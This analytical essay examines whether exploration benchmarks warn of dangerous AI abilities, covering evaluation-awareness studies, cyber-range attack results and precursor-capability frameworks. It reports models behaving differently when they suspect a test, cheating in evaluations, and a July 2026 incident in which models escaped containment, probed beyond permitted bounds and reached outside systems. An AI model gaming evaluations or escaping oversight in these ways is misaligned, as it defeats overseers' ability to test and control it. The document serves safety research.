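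Adding the newest models might not help, because the best ones' Provider Adapter scores on ARC-AGI-3 are too close together to compare with their scores on other tests. Their scores with the Standard harness still differ, but partly because some models take better notes than others.

Developers may also train their models on tasks like the tests. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation of the general component, in which one ability improves performance everywhere, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many unrelated abilities at once. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. Private games prevent a model from memorising answers, but researchers can't tell from them how much the model has practised similar games.

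Scores on two exploration tests could also agree because both tests reward caution. Hugging Face tested 12 models on a version of Eleusis, a card game in which players deduce a hidden rule. A model's caution or boldness affected its success almost as much as its ability to find the rule did. Tests that both penalise early guesses might therefore favour the same cautious models, whether or not those models choose better experiments.

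### Inferring abilities from what tasks demand

Instead of comparing many models, researchers can study one model's results across tasks that differ in known ways. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) do this in four steps:

1. Describe each task by the features that make it difficult.
2. Write a formula that connects those features and the agent's abilities to its chance of success.
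3. Use the agent's successes and failures to work out which levels of ability are most probable.
4. Predict how the agent will do on new tasks.

They applied the method to 68 entries in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents find rewards in a simulated 3D arena. They chose 69 simple tasks and described each by the reward's size, its distance and its position relative to the agent. They used the results to infer each agent's navigation ability, its visual ability, any preference for left or right, and the amount of unexplained variation.

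Without the last two, a simplified version of their formula is

P(success) = σ(navigation ability − navigation demand) × σ(visual ability − visual demand)

The formula multiplies the two terms because good navigation can't make up for failing to see the reward. For example, an agent whose navigation exceeds the demand by 2 but whose vision falls short by 2 has a success rate of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%. One failure wouldn't show which ability was lacking, but if the agent easily reached larger rewards in the same places, vision would be the likely weakness.

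The two abilities were correlated across the entries, as we would expect if there were a general factor, but some agents with middling scores were noticeably better at one than the other. Because the method analyses each agent separately, adding a new agent doesn't change the other agents' results.

To test for a shared exploration skill, researchers could rate every level of ARC-AGI-3 and WITNESS by how many rules the agent has to find, how much each response from the environment reveals, how much the agent has to remember and how long a plan it needs. They could then estimate an agent's abilities from one test and predict which levels it would pass in the other. If a single exploration ability predicted results on both tests well, and better than general ability alone, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared skill than a correlation between total scores. The project behind the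 *ADELE technical blog* takes a related approach, rating tasks by the abilities they demand.

Ning and colleagues' rule cards already provide a control for how hard a rule is to use once the model knows it. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 text games with hidden rules and goals, includes a similar comparison in which Gemini 3.1 Pro is given the true rules.

The method still depends on the researchers' choice of features and formula. For instance, if they left out the difficulty of reading a raw grid, a model with poor perception would look like a poor explorer. Checking predictions on a new kind of test can expose such mistakes, but only if the new test lacks that unmeasured difficulty.

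## Safety evaluations: situational awareness and reconnaissance

Evaluators also directly test situational awareness and reconnaissance, two of the more dangerous abilities. If these abilities depend on blind probing, the tests should require it. Most situational awareness tests only require the model to read a text and recognise what kind of situation it comes from, which involves no probing. Reconnaissance tests do require probing, but they are part of larger security exercises, and the published scores don't show how much of the result comes from gathering information.

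### Knowing facts about oneself

*Taken out of context* (2023) gives a demanding definition of situational awareness. A model must know in technical detail how developers train, test and release models like it, recognise which of these stages it is in, and know that the facts apply to itself. The paper compares a model without this last kind of knowledge to a man who knows some facts about Brad Pitt but not that he is Brad Pitt. Such a model could know all about safety tests but not use that knowledge while taking one.

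Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), an early large test, in 2024. It has seven task categories and more than 13,000 questions, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), the model's tasks include reporting facts about itself, recognising its own writing, identifying its deployment context, and following instructions that depend on self-knowledge. Such an instruction might be to give one answer if it is a language model and another if it is a person.

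The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) mostly measures what a model knows and notices, because a model can do well on much of it without investigating anything. A model that knows which company developed it probably learned that in training. To recognise its own writing, a model has to compare a text with how it usually writes, but the evaluator supplies the text.

### Telling a test from real use

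In one part of SAD, models classify short excerpts as coming from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues built a separate benchmark for this ability in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's benchmark contained 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and that the best of nine frontier models distinguished test transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The best AUROC on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95.

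Li and colleagues collected a newer set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and gave them to 12 models. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions with two possible answers, such as whether the conversation probably came from a benchmark or from real use. If vₖ is 1 when answer k indicates a test and 0 otherwise, the transcript's score from K questions is

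P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) ÷ K

The researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model, because a fixed set had understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. The final AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model tested scored highest. All the tested models are now well behind the leaders, so current models can probably do better.

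Some of this success may come from crude differences between the two sets of transcripts. About 76% of the test transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and most of the others are coding sessions. A judge that labelled every chat a test and everything else real would reach an AUROC of 0.60. That is a fairer baseline than 0.5, though the models' results are still well above it.

Writing style also affects how realistic a model finds a conversation. In a separate experiment, six models rated the realism of real conversations that they had each taken part in. All six rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, although it should have explained none, since every conversation was real. A model that seems to recognise its circumstances may therefore be responding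 partly to another model's writing style.

Whether a model's answer indicates that it is in a test can depend heavily on how the question is worded. On two benchmarks built from realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never indicated a test when it was asked about the motivation for the conversation, but usually did when it was asked about the conversation's origin. Both answers can be true, because a test can consist of a practical task, but the difference makes it harder to say what it means for a model to "know" that it is in a test.

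A good AUROC also doesn't mean a model could identify tests reliably in practice. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests and 10% of real conversations, and one conversation in a thousand is a test. Fewer than 1% of the conversations it flags would then be tests. In the set that Li and colleagues used, more than half the transcripts were tests, so false alarms would make up a much smaller share of the flagged transcripts. An elaborate safety scenario may still look so unlike ordinary use that a model can be confident it is a test.

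A model can distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with six models, using 200 prompts from real use and 200 from tests. For each model, a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt using only the model's internal activity. But in a larger sample of 3,000 responses per model, more than 93.9% contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested.

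This doesn't quite show that the models silently believed they were being tested. The classifier also worked to some extent on base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. It may have detected that the prompts were different kinds of text, which a model could represent without concluding anything about its own situation.

### Thinking about tests during a task

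*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Older models mentioned tests less often. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs, and a report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. The tests differed, so these figures don't form a single trend.

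The 96% measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how well it can tell tests from real work. It was in a test every time, so a model that always suspected one would have scored 100%. To find out whether the model can tell the difference, evaluators would need to know how often it suspects a test during comparable real work. If that rate were also 96%, its suspicion would be useless for distinguishing the two.

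A model that considers whether it is being evaluated doesn't necessarily act differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which looked for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, a judge connected those signs to a choice the model had made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed those choices.

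A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may affect its behaviour more than knowing that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real work for OpenAI's customers and users. In both settings, an agent on a long task came across something relevant to safety, such as a warning or a restriction. All six models made the right choice less often in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it a purpose for the test had a large effect. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted the rate in opposite directions.

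In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 a task with a tempting shortcut, and tested the effect of adding a line that identified the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but for Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The result, which peralice calls very tentative, may fit the OpenAI study quite well despite seeming to contradict it, because the added line reveals part of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it is a test.

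### Noticing and finding out

Suppose an agent has to work out whether a thermometer reading on its screen is live or a recording. It might notice that the date beside the reading is a year old. Or it might use blind probing, which here means turning on a heater to see whether the reading rises.

The main tests of situational awareness measure noticing, or something other than either ability.

| Test | What the model does | What the test measures |
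|---|---|---|
| SAD | Answers questions about itself and about short texts | Self-knowledge and noticing |
| Needham and colleagues | Labels finished transcripts | Noticing |
| Li and colleagues | Labels finished transcripts | Noticing |
| *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* | Responds to prompts | Noticing, as far as internal activity reveals it |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5.2 | Works on test tasks | How often it considers that it may be in a test |
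| Hsu and Arnesen | Works on a task, sometimes after learning that it is a test | How beliefs about the test relate to behaviour |

A model judging a finished transcript cannot probe, because nothing it does can change what comes next. An agent still working on a task could in principle run a check, but the 96% figure doesn't distinguish suspicions that came from a check from those that came from the wording. Scores on these tests could therefore rise without any improvement in blind probing.

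Evaluators could use the thermometer to test for it safely. They could remove the dates and other giveaways, let the agent use the heater, and ask it whether the reading is live. Suppose a live reading rises 90% of the time after the heater comes on, and a recording happens to rise at that moment 10% of the time. An agent that starts out 50% sure the reading is live should be 90% sure after seeing a rise. The check yields an average of 0.53 bits of information, as much as the best possible question in the Battleship experiments. Watching the thermometer without using the heater might yield almost none.

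To also test whether the agent tends to investigate, the evaluators could give it a different task where the answer matters, without mentioning the question.

The test would also have to score how the agent interprets the result. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that models told they were in a simulation, but connected to the real internet, tended to misread evidence that it was real. It also reported that one model spent a significant amount of time testing whether the environment was real and at first reached the wrong conclusion. An agent that starts out nearly certain of one answer needs strong evidence to change its mind, and instructions from the people running a test can easily make it that certain.

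### Scores on practice networks

Evaluators test reconnaissance mainly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent tries to carry out an attack from beginning to end. Designers divide the attack into stages, and the agent's score is the number of stages it completes or the share of runs in which it completes them all.

The attack on The Last Ones, UK AISI's first widely reported test network, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that the full attack would take a person about 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. In a later round of tests, the model also became the first to finish Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control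 system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports results for the institute's hardest network yet, which it describes as having stronger security than The Last Ones. The run counts below for both models come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

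| Results published, 2026 | Model | Practice network | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

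(An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.)

With so few runs, the change from three to six out of ten on The Last Ones could easily be chance. Twelve successes out of twelve could come from a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two newer models is far too large to be chance.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The article adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do in security work. These results therefore measure capability under favourable conditions. They don't show what the public versions would do, or whether any version would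 attack a network unasked.

### How much of the score is information gathering

None of these figures measures reconnaissance separately, but the April result allows a rough inference. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten runs, or about 220 in all. The three finished runs account for 96 of those steps, so the other seven ended after about 18 on average. Since the attack starts with reconnaissance, the opening search probably didn't stop most of them.

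An agent still has to gather information after the opening steps, because each new part of a network is unfamiliar when the agent reaches it. If a run fails at step 18, the step count doesn't show whether the agent hadn't found out enough about what was there or had failed to use what it found.

The share of runs an agent finishes also doesn't show whether its failures come from gathering information or from using it. In a network with ten stages, where the agent must find something out and then use it at each stage, an agent that finds what it needs 95% of the time and always uses it correctly will finish about 60% of its runs. So will an agent that always finds what it needs but uses it correctly only 95% of the time, although only the first agent has any weakness in gathering information.

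Evaluators could separate the two with a control like the rule cards in WITNESS, running the same agent with and without an accurate description of the network. A large improvement with the description would show that gathering information was the main difficulty, while a small one would point to planning or security skill. The comparison would no longer reveal much about GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, because the model already finishes every run without help.

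The effect of security knowledge is harder to remove from the result, because that knowledge helps with the search itself. Companies tend to arrange their networks in similar ways, so an agent that has read a lot about them can guess much of the layout before it starts and needs only a few queries to check. An agent equally skilled at probing but less knowledgeable would have to search more widely. *ExplorationBench* dealt with this problem by inventing a programming language that breaks the usual conventions. A practice network with an unconventional design would be a better test of blind probing, but a worse guide to what an agent could do to a real company.

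Practice networks may also reward careless probing. In the tiger problem, every listen carries a penalty, so the agent must decide whether another is worth it. On a real network, the penalty is the risk that a defender notices. No defender was watching Zero Energy, so an agent there could make as many queries as its time and computing limits allowed. Its success shows that it found out enough, but not that it did so with few queries. Infosecurity Magazine also quotes UK AISI's caution that the April result applied to weakly defended systems "where access to a network has been gained", so that test didn't cover getting in from outside.

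Comparing the network results with tests of exploration doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy and on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3, but only somewhat better on the first five levels of WITNESS. Astra is better than Sol at most things and may have had more security training, so a comparison of only two models can't isolate which advantage caused the difference in their network results.

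### Exercises that look like exercises

Recognising a test can help an agent gather information. Li and colleagues included transcripts from Cybench, a set of security exercises. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always classified these as tests when asked whether they were authentic, but did so less consistently when asked where they came from. A model that recognises an exercise can infer that somebody designed it and that it probably has a solution. On a real network there may be nothing to find, and the agent has to decide when to give up. The models in *SeekerGym* found this difficult and were poor at estimating how much they had yet to find.

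Zero Energy reduces this advantage because its designers didn't deliberately plant a way through. The models found ways that UK AISI hadn't placed. This is the best evidence from the practice networks that agents can discover something unknown, since they couldn't succeed just by working out what the designer had in mind. They may still have benefited from assuming that a solution existed.

Familiarity with the exact wording of a test can also affect results. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 behaved well on the published prompts of one alignment test but not on reworded versions. METR attributed this to training that had fitted the model to those prompts. The test measured behaviour rather than security skill, but developers could fit a model to a well-known security exercise in the same way. A new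 practice network protects against this only until its details, or close imitations of them, enter the training data.

An agent may complete a task without doing what the test was meant to measure. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, including cases where a model could appear to complete a difficult task by exploiting the task or its environment. In a test of information gathering, an agent that ignored the practice network and worked out how the scoring software functioned would have shown great skill at blind probing, but its score would count as evidence of skill at attacking networks.

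## Risk analysis: whether information gathering gives early warning

Some AI governance researchers want developers to watch for the simpler abilities that a dangerous ability depends on, so they have time to respond before the dangerous one appears. Skill at blind probing is a natural candidate, but the dates of events in 2026 suggest that ARC-AGI-3, the best-known test of it, would have given little or no warning of a serious containment failure that July.

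### Splitting a dangerous ability into parts

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024), then at Apollo Research, call these simpler abilities precursory capabilities and define them as "but for" skills, meaning that the dangerous act would be impossible without them. A thief who robs a vault, for example, has to open the lock, which takes skill with tools, knowledge of locks and good hand-eye coordination. More basically, the thief has to be able to see or feel the vault.

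Pistillo and Stix arrange such skills in zones that lead towards a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. In the zones furthest from the red line, a model can reason about itself and about the people who oversee it. In closer zones, it can reason about the need to undermine that oversight, and then achieve goals covertly. At the red line, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

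Each zone comes with a proposed duty to share information. A developer that finds one of these abilities before release should tell a government AI safety institute immediately. The closer the ability is to the red line, the more tightly the institute should guard the information, and institutes in different countries should alert each other. The proposal has no legal force. It interprets a promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers made voluntarily in 2024, to share "more detailed information" with trusted bodies. Disclosure at the time could be much slower. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish its system card, which describes its safety testing, until August.

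Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) also suggests using these abilities as tripwires in companies' safety policies, so that reaching one would trigger a safeguard.

In principle, testing for a skill that is necessary for causing harm is more useful for ruling out danger than for predicting it. Someone who can't handle tools won't break into a vault, but most people who can handle tools never rob one. A low score on a good test of such a skill would therefore be reassuring, while a high score would show only that one obstacle is gone.

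Stix was more cautious a year later. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) write that researchers still have a limited understanding of how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. They focus instead on where people deploy a system, what it can access and what it has permission to do.

### Where information gathering appears

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The report lists seven abilities that could contribute to loss of control. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of where information gathering might be involved.

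| Ability in the report | What the agent might have to find out |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | What stands between it and its goal |
| Deception | What people already know |
| Theory of mind | What people believe and want |
| Situational awareness | Whether it is in a test, and how people could modify it |
| Oversight evasion | What monitoring exists |
| Persuasion | What would change someone's mind |
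| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Where else it could run |

None of the seven is information gathering. Situational awareness comes closest, because its definition covers the ability to "access and use" information about the model and its context. But that definition doesn't distinguish a model that already has the information from one that has to find it.

Pistillo and Stix also reproduce a list of eight simpler abilities that Anthropic once used as early checkpoints for dangerous autonomy. One of them, navigating computer systems, is fairly close to blind probing.

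The absence of information gathering from the report's list is weak evidence against the precursor idea, because Bengio and colleagues call the list non-exhaustive and say that experts disagree about which combination of abilities loss of control would require. Information gathering may be too general to list. In their vault example, Pistillo and Stix describe hand-eye coordination as a basic skill that many actions need, whereas locksmithing leads to something more specific. If blind probing is like hand-eye coordination, it belongs far from the red line, and any warning it gave would be early but vague.

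### The argument in three premises

The case for using blind probing as an early warning has three premises:

1. To do something dangerous in an unfamiliar system, an agent has to find out how the system works.
2. Harmless tests measure its ability to do that.
3. Scores on those tests rise before the dangerous ability appears.

An agent that starts out knowing nothing about a system almost by definition needs to find out how it works, but few real systems are that unfamiliar. Most use common software in common ways, and a model's training data may include the manuals. An agent could also get a description from a person or another agent, in which case only one member of a group needs to be good at searching.

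How much the skill matters therefore depends on what the agent already has. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An agent's skill at probing adds nothing for a criminal who already has a map of the target network, but it could be what an agent still needs to escape when it is alone in a container that nobody has described to it. So the premise is most plausible for escape from an unusual container and least plausible for attacks on ordinary systems.

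Establishing whether harmless tests measure the skill is harder. For each study reviewed in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) ask whether the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, whether it covers the whole ability, and whether the result would hold in real use.

ARC-AGI-3 has weaknesses as a measure of blind probing. Its score also depends on planning and note-taking, it doesn't test whether an agent would decide to investigate, and its games contain no defender who might notice a clumsy probe. There is also little evidence that the skill carries over to real systems. Training on tasks with hidden rules has produced only small gains on other puzzles, and nobody has tested its effect on reconnaissance.

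### Comparing the dates

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security evaluation left the environment meant to contain them and gained access to outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. That month, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, scored 7.8% on the Standard version of ARC-AGI-3.

The other dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

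| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent with internet access it wasn't supposed to have |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity, and staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 9 | OpenAI announces that it is treating Sol as having High capability in cybersecurity |
| July | Sol scores 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and the incident takes place |
| September | GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on the same version of ARC-AGI-3 |

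Low scores would have falsely reassured an evaluator waiting for a high Standard score until about two months after the incident. If the models needed to find hidden structure and the Standard score measured that skill well, Sol should have struggled to take part at all. So at least one of those assumptions is doubtful.

The problem was more likely in the measurement, because the Standard harness understated what Sol could do. On July 29, OpenAI reported that, with its two memory settings switched on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* interprets this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI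 at a disadvantage. A better harness would have shown more of Sol's ability, but OpenAI published these results after the incident.

Watching for a change in performance rather than a high score would have worked a little better. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Sol was the first verified frontier model to solve an ARC-AGI-3 game. Its score was about five times Claude Opus 4.8's 1.5% in May. Either fact could have served as a warning, but only in the month of the incident.

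However, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a stronger research model that it never intended to release, and a smaller part to Sol. It describes the research model as comparable to Sol in scale, but outsiders can infer little from that about how well it could probe. Without an ARC-AGI-3 score for that model, they can't tell whether the test would have worked. Running the test in June could have given OpenAI a few weeks' warning if the model had scored 60%, but not if it had scored 8%. Sol's published score gave no useful warning, but that doesn't show that every harmless test would have failed.

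Outside evaluators usually test models around the time of release, so they can't warn anyone about a model that stays inside the company. The duty that Pistillo and Stix propose could help because it applies before release, but only if the developer runs the test and reports the result.

The date of an incident is also a poor guide to when an ability first appeared, because a model may have the ability for months before it has an opportunity or a reason to use it. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had already completed an attack on one of UK AISI's practice networks, although that network was weakly defended. The best Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 in March was 0.5%, from a different model. These results make it less likely that a Standard score would have risen before the danger did.

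Whether a warning is early also depends on which danger it is meant to predict. Stix and colleagues distinguish deviations, which cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain, from two more serious degrees of loss of control, the worst of which is human extinction. The July incident was probably a deviation. The scores from July could still turn out to be an early warning of the more serious kinds.

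A useful warning must also leave time to act. Suppose a model's score on a harmless task crosses its threshold three months before the dangerous ability appears. If evaluators test every two months, they could notice up to two months late, which would leave as little as one month to respond. A developer that needs six weeks to strengthen its containment could then finish two weeks after the ability appears. Astra's Standard score came only about two months after Sol's, so models could cross a threshold in that interval without anyone noticing until the next test.

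One incident can't establish a typical delay. A better study would save many versions of several models during training. Each version would take a harmless probing test and a contained test of the dangerous ability, both in the same harness. The researchers would set both thresholds in advance and record which one each model crossed first. A consistent gap would support the timing premise much more strongly than any comparison of published scores.

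### A skill that every useful agent needs

Skill at blind probing helps with so much ordinary work that a threshold on it would include many useful systems. If 20 models passed the threshold and two were dangerous, restricting all 20 would restrict 18 for no safety benefit.

Pistillo and Stix's proposal asks developers to share information, not to withhold models, and passing a threshold could lead to closer testing instead of an automatic restriction. False alarms would then do less harm, but a threshold is useful only while some models pass and others fail. The best models already score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when they can keep their reasoning, so passing it no longer identifies which of them needs closer attention. According to Bengio and colleagues, most leading developers already test new models for abilities relevant to loss of control, so a general probing threshold would add little for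 them. It might still help a smaller developer decide when to start more expensive tests.

The objection is harder to answer when the threshold is the kind of tripwire Apollo Research suggests, because crossing it would trigger safeguards, which would have to be practical to apply to nearly every capable agent.

### Knowledge in place of probing

A model can also become dangerous by gaining knowledge, without getting better at blind probing. CSIS attributes models' rapid progress in cybersecurity partly to heavy training on code and to developers' preference for skills whose results are easy to check. A model trained this way could score higher on security tests while its scores on invented puzzles stayed the same.

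Prior knowledge has limits, because a model still has to check its guesses and investigate anything unusual. On the practice network Zero Energy, models found routes that the designers hadn't deliberately placed. But this shows only that probing is useful. If a model can rely mostly on what it already knows, probing isn't necessary in familiar systems, and a low score on a puzzle can't rule out danger there.

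### Testing for the danger directly

Evaluators can avoid these problems by testing dangerous tasks directly. A test of network attacks doesn't require assuming that skill at puzzles carries over to them. OpenAI had identified the danger from Sol in its own assessment while Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score was still low.

Direct tests can be dangerous because they may require an evaluator to give a model a harmful task or switch off its safeguards. In the July incident, OpenAI's models escaped while it was running a direct test with reduced safeguards. Puzzles require neither, so the risk is usually much lower, although some agents in the WITNESS experiments looked outside the game for its rules.

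Direct tests of security skill can give early warning because they can measure partial progress. With each new version, a model may complete more stages of an attack before it can finish the whole thing. CSIS cites a UK AISI report from May that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and a trend like that can give warning without any puzzle. So I'm not convinced by the possible objection that a direct test detects a danger only once it exists. The best case for harmless tests is that they are cheap and safe enough to run often, including during training, not that they predict security skill better than security tests do.

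### Motive and opportunity

A test of ability also doesn't measure whether a model will use that ability. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores models on three factors: misaligned motive, harmful capability and skill at evading monitoring. It multiplies the three scores, so a low value for any one keeps the product low. For example, a model with a capability of 0.9, a motive of 0.1 and an evasion score of 0.5 gets 0.045. A less capable model, with 0.6 for both capability and motive and the same evasion score, gets 0.18, four times as much.

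The researchers compared these scores with the behaviour of 13 models in 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure if the model achieved a harmful objective and got past a monitor. The overall score correlated at 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Some agreement is also expected because the researchers built the simulated cases around the same factors they had scored. Still, GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite having similar capabilities, so capability alone was a poor guide to failure.

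Huang and colleagues include exploration beyond the assigned task in their score, but they treat it as a motive, which they call curiosity. This separates an agent's skill at finding hidden structure from its tendency to look for it without being asked.

The July incident supports this distinction. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to its research model and found that attempts to probe outside the permitted bounds had become more common during the run. Training had then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI also lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of the incident. A record of how often agents probed outside those bounds might have given more warning than their scores on games.

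The rise may have been harder to see at the time, because OpenAI found it with a monitor it had improved using what it learned from the incident. People did notice other signs in late May and June, but the leaders handling the security response in early July didn't know how significant those observations were, and the evaluations resumed. Even a good warning wouldn't have helped much unless it reached someone who understood it and could stop the work.

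### Abilities in combination

Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties linked to loss of control, including agency, self-preservation and strategic deception, but not information gathering. Three of the researchers rated each study independently and settled differences by majority vote. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study got the top rating for whether its results would hold in real use. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the models involved in the July incident.

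Its most relevant criticism is that researchers mostly test these properties one at a time. Dangerous properties may reinforce each other, and they may depend on harmless abilities such as running code, navigating a computer or searching the web. Blind probing fits among these supporting abilities.

Suppose an escape requires three abilities, and an agent succeeds at each half the time. If the three are independent, it escapes in 12.5% of attempts. Better probing would raise that to 22.5% if it improved one of the abilities to 90%, and to about 73% if it improved all three to 90%. A test of probing alone would show the same improvement in both cases, so an evaluator couldn't use it to distinguish them.

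Isolated tests can also exaggerate the danger. An agent might do well on three short tests but lose track of its findings when one long task requires all three abilities. Uuk and colleagues warn that results from isolated tests may overstate or understate the risk.

The review also discusses a broader version of the precursor idea, in which the ability to carry out many ordinary tasks alone might lead to dangerous specialised abilities. It calls this plausible, but the studies of agency it covers didn't test it. Testing it for blind probing would mean measuring that skill and the dangerous ability in the same models, then changing how much the agent has to find out for itself.
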